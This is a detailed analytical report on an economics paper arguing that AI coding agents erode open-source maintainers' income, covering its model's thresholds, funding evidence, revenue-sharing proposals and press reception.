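In their conclusion, Koren and colleagues call the vibe discount the critical threshold. They say quality declines as adoption grows if ρ exceeds σ/θ, which is 0.5 at the preferred values. They don't derive this condition, but it follows from the welfare condition when all income depends on use.

When the first 1% of users switch to agents, the reward falls by ρ%. Packages become about 1/θ% more useful, enough to offset a σ/θ% fall in the reward. Quality and welfare therefore decline if ρ is greater than σ/θ and rise if it is smaller.

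This is exact only for those first users. In the model, 70% of people use agents only if agents are very good, and agents that good make up for a larger loss. The highest discount that leaves users no worse off therefore rises from 0.5 when hardly anyone uses AI to 0.59 at v = 50% and 0.65 at v = 70%.

The conclusion leaves out the recovery that can follow an initial loss. At a discount of 0.6, quality and welfare fall at first, but users are only 1.5% worse off at the lowest point, when a third of them have switched. They regain their original welfare at 56% adoption and are 32% better off at 90%, although developers then start only half as many projects as before AI. Quality declines throughout adoption only at ρ = 1. So σ/θ is best read as a safe limit below which users never lose. Above it, they may lose for a time and then recover.

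### How the answers change with the parameters

The next table compares the two targets, assuming that all income depends on use. Each row changes only the item named in its first column. The paper reports the 11% and the 84% in the first row, and the other figures in the table are calculations from its formulas.

| Case | Fall in reward that keeps the number of projects started | AI-mediated users must then bring in | Fall in reward that keeps user welfare | AI-mediated users must then bring in |
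|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred values, θ = 3, v = 70% | 11% | 84% | 45% | 35% |
| v = 30% | 4% | 88% | 16% | 46% |
| v = 90% | 21% | 77% | 68% | 24% |
| θ = 4 | 9% | 88% | 36% | 48% |
| θ = 10 | 4% | 95% | 17% | 76% |
| β = 2/3 | 20% | 72% | 45% | 35% |
| σ = 1, γ = 2 | 11% | 85% | 33% | 53% |
| Labour cost falls by a third | 30% | 56% | 52% | 25% |

Nobody has measured θ well, and while the 84% barely depends on it, the 35% depends on it a great deal. If people switch to agents for a small advantage (θ = 10), AI-mediated users would have to bring in 76% of what direct users do to prevent harm to users. The paper also regards σ = 1.5 as an upper bound, and a lower σ makes packages harder to replace, so the 35% is probably too low for that reason also.

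Each AI-mediated user can contribute less when there are more of them because, in the model, wider adoption of agents implies that the agents are better. If people adopted agents because an employer told them to, a high v would be weak evidence that agents were useful, and the lower requirement at v = 90% would not apply.

The share of income that must survive also depends on the cost of upkeep. If worthless bug reports and pull requests raised the sharing cost, τ, by half, the share needed to keep users as well off would rise from 35% to 53%.

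### Which target makes sense

Koren and colleagues don't explain why the number of projects started before AI is the right thing to preserve. This is odd because developers in the running example never release 20 of the 25 projects they start. By that standard, the flood of little-used apps that Demirer and colleagues found would count as a success. Malo and colleagues cite the paper's warning about maintainers as a reason to measure continued use and maintenance, not just the number of projects.

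Economic theory also gives no general reason to want more entry. *Specialization, Complexity & Resilience in Supply Chains* (2025) notes that in one common class of models, business stealing exactly cancels the benefit that newcomers create but don't capture. The case for more projects therefore has to rest on what users gain from them.

If the aim is to sustain open source "at its current scale", in the abstract's words, the number of released packages seems a more natural measure. That number falls in step with the reward, so the reward could not fall at all unless the sharing cost also fell. Theorem 4 is too lenient by this standard. A company whose product depends on a thousand existing packages might well prefer the stricter standard, because it cares more about upkeep than about new projects.

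Keeping users as well off as before AI has a clearer justification, but it is a low standard because it allows the loss of variety to cancel everything users gain from capable agents. Even the 35% may be too low to prevent harm, since the model omits the cost of replacing a package that a finished program relies on and the loss of users who would have become maintainers.

Policymakers would do better to treat 35% as a minimum and ask whether further support is worth its cost. By the paper's formulas, a 1% rise in the total reward increases user welfare by 0.75%, so extra support is worthwhile under the same condition as extra projects were before AI. Open source almost certainly meets that condition at both bounds. Neither bound is therefore a natural stopping point, but the formulas are too crude to determine a better one.

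### How much income is already independent of use?

Koren and colleagues write that funding from companies and foundations is substantial but "falls well short of this level [84%] in many OSS ecosystems". A footnote cites the paper's empirical section as support. The only figure there on the make-up of income is large enterprises' 69% share of the market for open-source services, which doesn't show how much income depends on use.

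Better surveys don't measure α either. For the *2024 Open Source Software Funding Report*, Boysel, Nagle and colleagues (2024) asked organisations what they give to open source. Among the 159 that reported usable amounts, employees' labour made up 86% of the value. Although this is above the 84%, it doesn't show that open source is already safe, because the survey left out everything maintainers get from other sources, including reputation and sales to individual users. One respondent also reported $622 million of the $1.45 billion in labour, and without that entry the labour share would be about 78%.

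Little of the cash goes directly to maintainers. *Understanding the State of Open Source Funding in 2024* (Carter and Woodward, 2024) breaks down $162 million of these organisations' payments. Of that, 57% went to contractors, 37% to foundations, projects and communities, and 4%, or about $6.5 million, to maintainers.

Grams's *Who's paying the maintainers?* reports a 2024 survey of more than 400 maintainers by Tidelift, a company that pays some maintainers for their work. Employers paid 24% of respondents to maintain a project, and 25% received money through donation programmes. Foundations paid 3% and governments 1%, while 47% were unpaid. These are shares of respondents rather than of income, so a $50 donation counts the same as a full salary. About 30% of respondents were Tidelift partners, which probably makes payment look more common than it is.

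The unpaid 47% are the hardest to fit into the formula, because their reward is not money. A volunteer who maintains a package because their own program needs it has an α close to 1, and would carry on if every other user switched to an agent. A volunteer who does it for recognition may have an α close to 0. Whitacre, who sees open source as a gift community, objects to the claim that businesses like Tailwind Labs "sustain" it and prefers to say that they subsidise it. If most maintainers see their work as a gift, α could be high even where funding is scarce. But people who give things away often like to hear from those who use them, and agents don't send thanks, so α could also be lower.

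The paper's claim that present funding falls well short may hold for packages like Tailwind but not for those like Svelte, whose maintainer Vercel pays a salary. A better estimate would require asking maintainers of a random sample of widely used packages where their income comes from and whether they would keep maintaining the packages if they stopped hearing from users.

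## Proposals to pay maintainers and what has been tried

Koren and colleagues end their paper with three ways to replace the income that maintainers lose when agents read documentation on users' behalf. AI companies could share subscription revenue with maintainers, companies and governments could donate more, and maintainers could sell products that people can buy without visiting a website. Donations and sales have long been tried, but revenue sharing has hardly been tried, so its prospects depend on details that the paper leaves open.

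### How a "Spotify for open source" would work

The idea is named after Spotify, which pays for music out of subscriptions according to how often people play it. Koren and colleagues note that AI companies already measure use in detail, including tool calls and package downloads. They think audited records of which packages agents load would cost little compared with running the models, and would reveal little about users.

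In one version, when an agent loads a package into a project, the AI company's software would record the package's name, the month and an anonymous number for the project. An outside auditor would check a sample of the records and compare the totals with the registries' download counts. The company would then divide a fixed share of its subscription revenue among packages in proportion to their accepted uses. It would use the funding links that npm packages can include to find where to send the money.

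Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people each pay $20 a month for a coding agent and the company sets aside 5% of that $2 million, or $100,000. One "use" means one package in one project in one month, and the auditor accepts a million uses, so each is worth 10 cents. A calendar package used in 20,000 projects earns $2,000 that month, and a package used in 50 projects earns $5.

Most packages would earn very little, and Whitacre notes that artists don't love Spotify either. If 10,000 packages shared the $100,000, the average payment would be $10. The median would be about $7 if popularity followed the paper's preferred Pareto slope, and $1.40 with the slope from its full sample. (Neither median is in the paper.)

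By the paper's figures, maintainers' whole reward is twice the development cost but only about 0.2% of what software is worth to its users, so AI companies could replace what maintainers lose for a tiny part of what customers gain. Koren and colleagues expect revenue sharing to bring the vibe discount, ρ, towards zero. That would require paying maintainers as much for each AI-mediated user as a direct user once brought in. Payments of $7 a month also wouldn't replace the recognition or job offers that were part of the old reward.

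### What the counts would miss

If the AI company pays only for packages that its agent picks, maintainers of indirect dependencies, which make up about 64% of the components in a typical application, get nothing. If it also pays the same amount for each dependency those packages bring in, the number of uses in the example rises to about 2.8 million and each is worth 3.6 cents. The calendar's author then earns $720 instead of $2,000, but could earn about $3,500 by splitting the calendar into five packages. JavaScript already has many very small packages without this incentive.

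Thanks.dev spreads a company's money along the chain of packages instead, and youngju.dev (2026) describes it as automatic sponsorship based on the dependency graph. An AI company could do something similar if each package kept half of its payment and passed the rest to its dependencies. Splitting a package would then create no extra money, although authors could still add their own packages as dependencies to reduce the share that goes to other people's.

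Payment per use also gives people a reason to fake usage. In the example, someone with one $20 subscription could have an agent create 1,000 empty projects that load their own package, and collect about $100. The company could remove the profit by dividing each subscriber's money separately. Since 5% of $20 is $1, a fake subscriber could then direct at most $1 to anyone. This kind of protection would be necessary because people already flood registries with packages. In *OSS Is Going Just Great*, Nesbitt lists a 2025 campaign that put more than 150,000 packages on npm, but doesn't give a motive.

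Download counts would be a worse basis for payment because the same software is often downloaded repeatedly. In *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026), Brian Fox of Sonatype, which runs Java's main registry, complains that some large organisations download the same 10,000 components a million times a month. In a joint statement, the Eclipse Foundation's *Open infrastructure is not free*, several registries blame heavy traffic on automated builds and scanners that often don't keep copies of what they download.

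A package can also stay useful long after the agent has finished. An agent might install the calendar and never open the project again, while the program runs for five years. The calendar's author would get 10 cents for five years of upkeep. The AI company could pay more for a first use, but it can't see whether the program is still running, and few businesses would want it to know.

The logs would also not record code that an agent reproduces without importing it. Bleasel reports that in March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a Python package, rewrote it with Claude and replaced its licence with a more permissive one. The original author objected that this was not a clean-room rewrite, meaning one made without reference to the old code. Two open-source lawyers lean towards the maintainer's side, and no court has ruled. If agents may rebuild packages freely, a fee per import would give AI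 companies a reason to rebuild them instead of importing them. A fixed share of revenue avoids this, because the company pays the same however many packages its agent loads.

Charging AI companies to read documentation might cover some of the copied code. In *AI search should sustain open source, not just index it*, Holscher offers them a licence to the pages of Read the Docs, which hosts documentation for many projects. Read the Docs would pass some of the revenue on to those projects. It had tested a similar arrangement with advertising, but a project needed a lot of traffic to earn a meaningful amount.

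An auditor can check what software an agent loaded but not whether that software was the best choice. Anthropic has bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, so if Anthropic's agent chooses between Bun and a rival, its choice could also determine whether the money leaves the company.

### Companies and models outside the scheme

An AI company that joined would bear the whole cost, while its competitors' customers used the same packages for free. Koren and colleagues say the scheme needs coordination among AI companies rather than new technology. Whitacre agrees, but coordination may be the hard part. He once proposed that cloud companies add a line for open source to their invoices, and he learned from a couple of conversations with likely candidates how much it would take to get them to act.

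Partial membership would still help a lot, by the paper's formulas. Suppose that companies serving 30% of AI-mediated users paid as much for each as a direct user used to bring in. With 70% of users on agents and θ = 3, maintainers' reward would fall by 49% instead of 70%. Users would be 5% worse off than before AI, instead of 36%. (The paper does not report this case.)

Revenue sharing cannot cover models that people run on their own computers, because there is no subscription revenue to share and nobody else sees the logs. Open models, which anyone can download, are a partial exception, since many people use them through hosting companies that could join, but they would contribute little. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites Mozilla figures in which open models account for 20% of use, measured in tokens (small pieces of text), but 4% of revenue. A token from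 an open model therefore brings in about a sixth as much as one from a closed model, so a fixed percentage of revenue would also give maintainers about a sixth as much per token.

### AI companies already pay a registry by use

A limited search found no AI company that has paid maintainers based on how much their software is used since January 2026. In the closest case, companies pay a registry instead. The non-profit Eclipse Foundation runs Open VSX, a registry of extensions for code editors, including Cursor, Amazon's Kiro and Google's Antigravity. In April 2026 the foundation began selling guaranteed service in tiers based on requests per second. Loungou (2026), in *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*, names Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google and Cursor as initial customers. Individual developers and open-source projects still pay nothing.

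Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's director, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that Open VSX took five years to reach 50 million downloads a month, then about a year and a half to reach 600 million as AI editors adopted it. Security staff cost more than bandwidth, and the team grew from one person to eight in a year. The foundation charges companies that make more than three requests a second, or 10,800 an hour, a rate no individual developer is likely to reach. Around 20 organisations account for most of the use.

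The foundation had tried asking for donations. Milinkovich said that many companies find it easier to pay an invoice than to approve a sponsorship, and a colleague added that donations are the first thing companies cut. Some of the heaviest users first contacted the foundation during an outage in July 2025, when they called to say their products depended on it.

AI companies will evidently pay for metered use when the supplier can slow them down or cut them off. A maintainer can't do that, because an open-source licence lets anyone use the code. The foundation has not described any share of the payments for the roughly 9,000 publishers whose extensions attract the traffic.

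Seldo (2026), in *Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to*, proposes that registries charge companies and automatically pass part of the money to maintainers. This would solve several problems of the Spotify scheme, because registries also deliver indirect dependencies and serve local models and customers of AI companies that refuse to join. The charge could be very small. OpenSSF, in *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026), expects registries to serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, so a thousandth of a cent per download would raise $100 million.

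Much of that would disappear once companies started keeping their own copies. Alpha-Omega, a security programme at the Linux Foundation, warns that charging for bandwidth encourages copying and that subscriptions encourage account sharing. The registries have formed a working group and want commercial users to pay, but so far they are trying to cover their own costs, and Seldo's plan would need them to raise much more.

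### Employers, sponsors and governments

Organisations contribute $7.7 billion a year to open source. In the 2024 funding survey, employees' time made up 86% of the value of contributions. If that share holds for the total, about $6.6 billion would be employees' time and $1.1 billion would be money. Respondents reported that 4% of the money went directly to maintainers, which would be about $43 million a year.

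On 17 March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, less than 0.2% of the survey's total. The money is for security, particularly to help maintainers handle the large number of findings from automated tools. In the model's terms, it offsets a rise in the sharing cost, τ, that AI helped cause, but does not replace the lost reward. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel developer, said in the announcement that grants alone would not solve the problem.

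Alpha-Omega, which manages the grants with OpenSSF, has made more than 70 awards since 2022, worth over $20 million. The average is nearly $290,000, which suits a registry or a large project better than a date-handling package with one maintainer.

Anthropic has also helped in kind. In February it offered open-source maintainers six free months of Claude Max, a paid plan, according to Nesbitt. That would save money for maintainers like Miguel de Icaza, who pays for his own review tools, but he would have to pay again afterwards.

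Sentry, which sells tools for tracking software errors, raised its annual open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million in October, according to Miricioiu's *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers* (2026). The average application that Black Duck audited contained 1,180 packages, and $1 million split evenly among that many would give each only about $850.

Koren and colleagues also mention GitHub Sponsors, which may depend more on direct contact than they suggest. People have to know that a package exists before they can sponsor its author, and those whose agent chose the package have no reason to look. Tailwind's sponsors came forward after its layoffs made the news, but other projects can't rely on that kind of publicity. At almost no cost, an AI company could try having its agent list the funding links of the packages it used at the end of a job.

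Some projects built on .NET, Microsoft's programming platform, require commercial users to pay for the ready-to-run copies they publish. *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* (Stannard, 2026) describes this charge, called the Open Source Maintenance Fee. One project charges $20 a month, so 500 paying companies would bring in $120,000 a year. A company could have an AI agent build a copy from the source code instead, but few would bother to do so to save $20 a month.

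Governments can pay for packages that no sponsor has heard of. Whitacre calls Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, part of the Sovereign Tech Agency, the best example of paying for open source through taxes. He also quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that people will ever consider voluntary payments sufficient. The argument for taxation is that everyone benefits from a shared package, but each company would rather let another pay for it. A tax-funded programme is difficult to run because officials have to choose the projects. If they want more packages and not just better ones, paying for upkeep is a better choice than paying for new development, according to the paper's formulas.

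### Selling what agents still need

Maintainers could also earn money from enterprise licences, fees for interfaces that other software calls (APIs) and services for developers. Koren and colleagues write that such income slows the decline but cannot prevent collapse if AI-mediated users bring in nothing. Their own formula implies otherwise. If 30% of the reward doesn't depend on use, that 30% survives even when every user has switched to an agent, so the number of packages levels off at 30% of what it was. At 90% adoption with θ = 3, users would be about 12% better off than before AI. (The paper reports neither result.)

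Hosting is the most promising service, because an agent can set up a database but somebody has to keep it running. According to Bleasel, AI tools create over 60% of new databases at Supabase, an open-source company that hosts them. A customer who arrives through an agent may be worth as much to Supabase as one who read the documentation. But agents also make it easier for people to host software themselves, which could reduce what they will pay for hosting.

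An employee of Neon, another database company, had AI rebuild the company's control panel in about half a day for around $100. He wanted to show that customers are really paying for the API behind it, which agents can use without the panel. ZITADEL, which sells login software, makes a similar case for support in *Open Source in the AI Era, why Risk Transfer Became the Product*, arguing that customers pay for someone else to take on the risk. Both companies are describing their own business, but the reasoning seems sound for databases and login systems. It seems weaker for a package that formats dates, which needs no hosting and carries very little risk that customers would pay someone else to take on.

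### Restrictive licences and closed code

Companies have tried to earn more by restricting their licences, with poor results. Seldo recounts three cases. Elastic restricted its search software in 2021 to stop Amazon from selling it as a service, and Amazon started an open-source copy called OpenSearch. HashiCorp restricted Terraform, a tool for managing servers, in 2023, which led to a rival called OpenTofu. Redis restricted its database in 2024, and within about a week the big cloud companies had backed a copy called Valkey. Elastic and Redis have since returned to open-source licences.

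AI agents weaken this approach further, because a licence covers a program's code and an agent can rebuild its behaviour. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open source, has a more ambitious plan. Slashdot's *Is It Time For Open Source to Start Charging For Access?* (2026) describes a non-profit company that would license a whole collection of software and distribute the fees to the developers. A company that wanted one package would have less reason to copy it if the licence also came with support and help with regulation. But the collection would have to be very good before anyone paid for it, and developers have little reason to join until someone pays.

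Cal.com closed its source code in April 2026, citing security. It said that AI scanners make open code "like giving attackers the blueprints to the vault". In a conversation with the head of the networking company Tailscale, published in *Web Summit Vancouver 2026* (apenwarr, 2026), Cal.com's chief executive said that AI models give different answers about whether a program is secure, so the company could not be sure its code was safe. The head of Tailscale was more optimistic, saying that most software has never had a security review and that AI can now review every change.

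Cal.com left a smaller version open, without features such as team scheduling and single sign-on. A few days after the closure, Discourse, which makes forum software, announced that it disagreed and would stay open source. Bleasel sides with Discourse. He also points out that agent-made copies most threaten businesses that start as Cal.com did, as a cheaper, open alternative to a well-known product. Closing the code may therefore have had a commercial benefit too, but the closure is not evidence that maintainers are closing projects because agents stopped people from reading the documentation.

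### The case for leaving things as they are

A Linux Foundation survey from November 2026 found that 72% of commercial open-source companies thought AI's effect on them was positive overall. They ranked brand and trust above code as their main competitive advantage. If they are right, the market is already adjusting. AI companies have also begun hiring maintainers. Anthropic bought Bun, which had no revenue, and OpenAI has announced a deal to buy Astral, which makes popular Python tools. Bleasel observes that either company could have copied the code for free, so they must have wanted the developers.

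Volunteers may not need a payment scheme either. Seldo thinks developers would write software even if nobody paid them, as singers would sing without an audience. The share of unpaid maintainers in Tidelift's surveys was the same in 2021, 2023 and 2024, and open source kept growing. Seldo concludes from this, more gloomily, that the system is stable because a new volunteer replaces each one who burns out.

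These arguments are convincing for companies with a service to sell and for projects that an AI company might want to buy. But a survey of companies that are still in business leaves out those that failed, as well as people who maintain a small package in the evenings. For these maintainers, a charge at the registry looks more realistic than a share of AI subscriptions, because a registry can refuse service to a company that doesn't pay. It would also fund packages that no agent chose and no sponsor has heard of.

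## How the press and developers received the paper

Developers were arguing about the paper within days of its release. A Hacker News discussion that began on 26 January 2026 had 285 comments by 3 February, when a user posted Hackaday's article about the paper on the same site (msolujic, 2026, *How vibe coding is killing open source*).

The commenters disagreed about whether maintainers were hearing too little from people or too much. One maintainer of several small projects said that bug reports and pull requests had stopped completely, and guessed that people now ask an AI for a solution instead of searching for a library. Others thought a flood of bad AI pull requests was the bigger danger. Both may be right about different projects, but only the first describes the paper's mechanism. Another commenter, who admitted to not having read the paper, disputed its abstract almost line by line.

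### What Koren told reporters

The technology news site The Register interviewed Koren in January, and PC Gamer's *'Vibe coding kills open source' claims new paper* quotes his main remarks. Koren said that "high-quality projects can still thrive" and that large ones would not disappear overnight. He was more worried about promising projects that never get going, which he called the "cold start problem", and about maintainers of marginally successful ones. "The proverbial 'random person in Nebraska' may give up," he said. The phrase comes from a web comic that, as Learner describes it, shows all modern digital infrastructure resting on one narrow block, which such a person maintains without thanks.

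These remarks are milder than the paper's title, and the model supports most of them. In the running example, the average released package earned 20 before AI. With 70% of users on agents, it would at first earn only about 11, just above its sharing cost of 10. Packages that had earned less than about 18 would no longer cover that cost, and their maintainers would give up. As developers then start fewer new projects, competition for users eases, and the same package ends up earning about 21.6, slightly more than before AI. (The paper reports none of these figures.) So good projects that survive the transition do thrive. The model doesn't include the cold start problem, because its formulas don't distinguish new packages from old ones.

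Koren also inferred from developers' rapid adoption of AI that people were paying less attention to open source, citing a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that Claude writes 70% to 90% of the company's code. That figure, like others for AI-written code, is weak evidence of how many people still read documentation.

Koren argued to 404 Media that vibe coding depends on people continuing to develop open source. SlashGear's *Looks Like Vibe Coding Is Just As Problematic As Everyone Thought* quotes him as saying that nobody can "freeze the current state of OSS and live off of that". He added that if open source collapses, vibe coding "will go down with it". In the paper's model, vibe coding does become less useful as packages disappear, as he warned. But direct use does too, because it needs the same packages, so the share of users who choose agents stays the same.

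By July, Koren was emphasizing motivation more than money. He told Learner that a developer who wants to be popular among humans has to ask why they should write something "only used by machines".

### Where the reports differ from the paper

SlashGear reports that AI reduces development costs by about 10–12% while maintainers could lose up to 70% of their revenue. The 70% follows directly from the share of AI-mediated use that Koren and colleagues assume, so it is neither a finding nor an upper limit. If they assumed a 90% share, the loss would be 90%.

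The cost saving also depends on the assumed share of users who adopt agents. The paper gives only the figure for a 70% share, a direct cut of 12% in development costs. By its formulas with θ = 3, the cut would be 4% at a 30% share and 23% at a 90% share. The loss of reward is much larger than the saving in each case, so SlashGear's comparison is right about which is larger, though it presents an illustration as a measurement.

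SlashGear also says the paper found that AI takes from open-source code without contributing anything new, and it warns that human-written material will run out. This is a common worry about training data, but the paper's argument would hold even if AI companies had all the training data they wanted.

The German technology site heise made a more serious mistake. Masiero's article, *Vibe Coding endangers the material basis for open-source projects*, begins by saying that the study recommends making open-source software available only for a fee. Koren and colleagues don't recommend this, and under their revenue-sharing proposal anyone could still download the packages for free. The body of the article comes closer to that proposal, describing a paid model that distributes revenue to maintainers and contributors. Masiero also quotes them as saying that slowing AI adoption is not the solution,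 which most other coverage left out.

Slashdot's 3 February summary of Koren and colleagues gives the 84% requirement but omits the assumed 70% share, which matters little because the requirement barely depends on it. A more important omission is that the 84% is meant to preserve the number of new projects, not the welfare of users. The summary also states without qualification that maintainers make money through documentation visits, bug reports and community interaction. Several readers took this to mean advertisements on documentation pages and were puzzled by the claim.

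404 Media reports that vibe coding is killing open source "faster than anyone predicted". The paper says only that the decline could be rapid, and it doesn't estimate how long it would take. It does show rapid adoption of AI tools.

Hackaday also objected to the "Spotify for open source" proposal because about 80% of artists on Spotify rarely have their tracks played and so earn almost nothing. It also cited reports that AI coding tools add 41% more bugs and make programmers 19% slower. If those results applied to today's agents, they would undermine half of the paper, because it assumes that agents make people more productive.

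Some readers also confused the paper's argument with complaints about AI slop. When members of the forum for Plone, an open-source program for managing websites, discussed Slashdot's item on the paper, one argued that AI helps experienced contributors who have little time. Another replied that most people use it to send thoughtless issues and pull requests, and described suspending offenders for 24 hours. Neither comment was about users who stop reading documentation. Koren and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion because they mention slop themselves. Learner distinguishes the two problems more clearly than most, but writes that Koren "found" that developers' reasons for contributing weaken when bots replace human users, which is an assumption in the January paper.

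### Does open source depend on contact with users?

Developers mainly objected that hardly any open source projects earn their money through contact with users. One commenter on Hacker News couldn't think of any project that did, and wrote that most projects earn nothing while the rest rely mainly on companies, support licences or grants. In the top comment on Slashdot, a user likewise wrote that the model describes a minority of open source. In *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?*, a developer called the paper's premise shaky for much the same reason.

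Most of the money in open source probably goes to large projects through large contracts, but most projects are small, and some of those rely on a donation link or advertisements in their documentation. One Slashdot reader objected that losing this income would not affect Firefox or Linux. Another replied that Firefox couldn't play video on most websites in a test version of Debian, a widely used form of Linux, because it depends on ffmpeg, a separate set of libraries that Debian hadn't supplied in a usable form. No maintainer had given up in that case, but it shows that a well-funded program can stop working properly because of a package its developers don't control.

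Koren and colleagues anticipated the objection. They write in their limitations section that income from engagement should be "interpreted broadly to include developer discovery and job opportunities". Koren also told The Register that developers could lose recognition, reputation and job prospects. These losses may also affect maintainers who have never been paid.

The strength of this reply depends on why people publish code. Bleasel divides these people into those who want to build a company or product, those who want to look like contributors, and those who enjoy making other developers' lives easier and expect nothing back. The reply applies best to people who want to be noticed. It also applies to companies that find customers through their documentation, but not to those that find them through a sales team. It hardly applies to people who expect nothing back or to engineers whose employers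 pay them to maintain a package.

The broader definition means that more developers have something to lose when a user switches to an agent, but it also weakens another part of the argument, because those developers are less likely to lose everything. The paper lists downloads, stars and citations as sources of reputation and career opportunities. An agent that installs a package adds to its downloads, and an employer may be impressed by ten million downloads even if agents made many of them.

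The paper's formulas show how much the objection matters. The table assumes that 70% of users go through agents, that θ = 3, and that AI-mediated users add nothing to the part of the reward that depends on contact. All the figures come from the paper's formulas, but the rows below the first do not appear in the paper.

| Share of reward that doesn't depend on contact | Projects started | Packages released | User welfare |
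|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| 30% | −50% | −49% | −5% |
| 60% | −23% | −28% | +23% |
| 90% | +6% | −7% | +49% |

If the critics are right that most of the reward comes from elsewhere, users would gain from AI, and open source would shrink somewhat but survive. The objection would therefore reverse the paper's conclusion about users, but it doesn't show that the mechanism is wrong.

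In the paper's formulas, every developer gets the same mix of rewards. But a salaried engineer may lose nothing to vibe coding, while a volunteer who works for recognition may lose most of their reward. If thousands of programs depend on that volunteer's package, the average loss across developers is misleading.

Some developers gave reasons for losing interest in open source that were unrelated to how many people read their documentation. One wrote on Hacker News that open source no longer made sense for them because employers and other programmers, who used to be impressed by the work involved, now assume that an AI did it. Some Slashdot readers didn't want to publish code that AI companies would absorb and resell. These losses could affect a project even if none of its users had switched to an agent, so the paper's formula for the reward would leave them out.

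### The dispute over the title

A Hacker News commenter called the title clickbait and quoted the paper's more measured conclusion as evidence. *Will “Vibe Coding” Kill Open Source?* dismissed the paper as another story about AI destroying something.

The critics have a point about the title, which leaves out a condition, but the abstract specifies that the losses occur when maintainers earn money "only through direct user engagement". The last paragraph presents the paper "not as a doom prophecy but as a call to action", meaning a call to change how maintainers are paid.

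The paper's text also makes a claim as strong as its title. Koren and colleagues write that under the traditional business model, collapse is "inevitable as adoption approaches universality." That follows from their assumptions, but the model is least believable when adoption is nearly total. A title with "could shrink" in it would have matched the results better, though it would probably have attracted fewer readers.

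404 Media and Hackaday strengthened the paper's claim in their headlines by changing "kills" to "is killing", which presented a theoretical result as a current event. PC Gamer kept the original wording in quotation marks and attributed it to the paper. In January, Koren and colleagues had evidence that contact was falling, but none that the supply of packages was falling, and the number of new packages has since grown faster.

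### Replies and later research

General searches for the paper's title found no reply from an AI company or open-source foundation and no published critique by another economist, though there may be some on companies' or economists' own pages. The most detailed response found was the essay by Whitacre, who accepts only part of the argument.

Foundations have been working on related problems. Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026) reports that the Open Source Security Foundation is expanding its advice on AI, including a guide to using it to find and fix security flaws. It also links to the Linux Foundation's November survey of commercial open-source companies. Neither the guide nor the survey appears to be a response to the paper.

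There has been little academic follow-up. *Vibe Coding*, the August research survey, uses the model as a theoretical framework but doesn't test it. It presents the model alongside an analysis of 470 open-source pull requests, in which the company CodeRabbit found 10.83 issues per pull request in code written with AI and 6.45 in other code. The model and the analysis are only loosely related, because the model doesn't assume or imply that AI-written code has more faults.

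The survey explains the loss to users better than the paper's introduction does, because it points to people who gain from AI and ignore the harm to a shared resource. But its summary of the main result leaves out the condition about how maintainers earn money.

Malo and colleagues cite the paper's warning about maintainers, and Zhang and colleagues study projects that adopt agents, not users who do. Searches for this report found no published study that estimates how readily users switch between using open-source software directly and using it through AI, or how much reward maintainers lose when users switch.

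The four authors seem to be furthest along in testing the argument, through their experiments with coding models. A search found no public statement from any of them after Learner's article of 11 July, and no version of the paper that contains the experiments.
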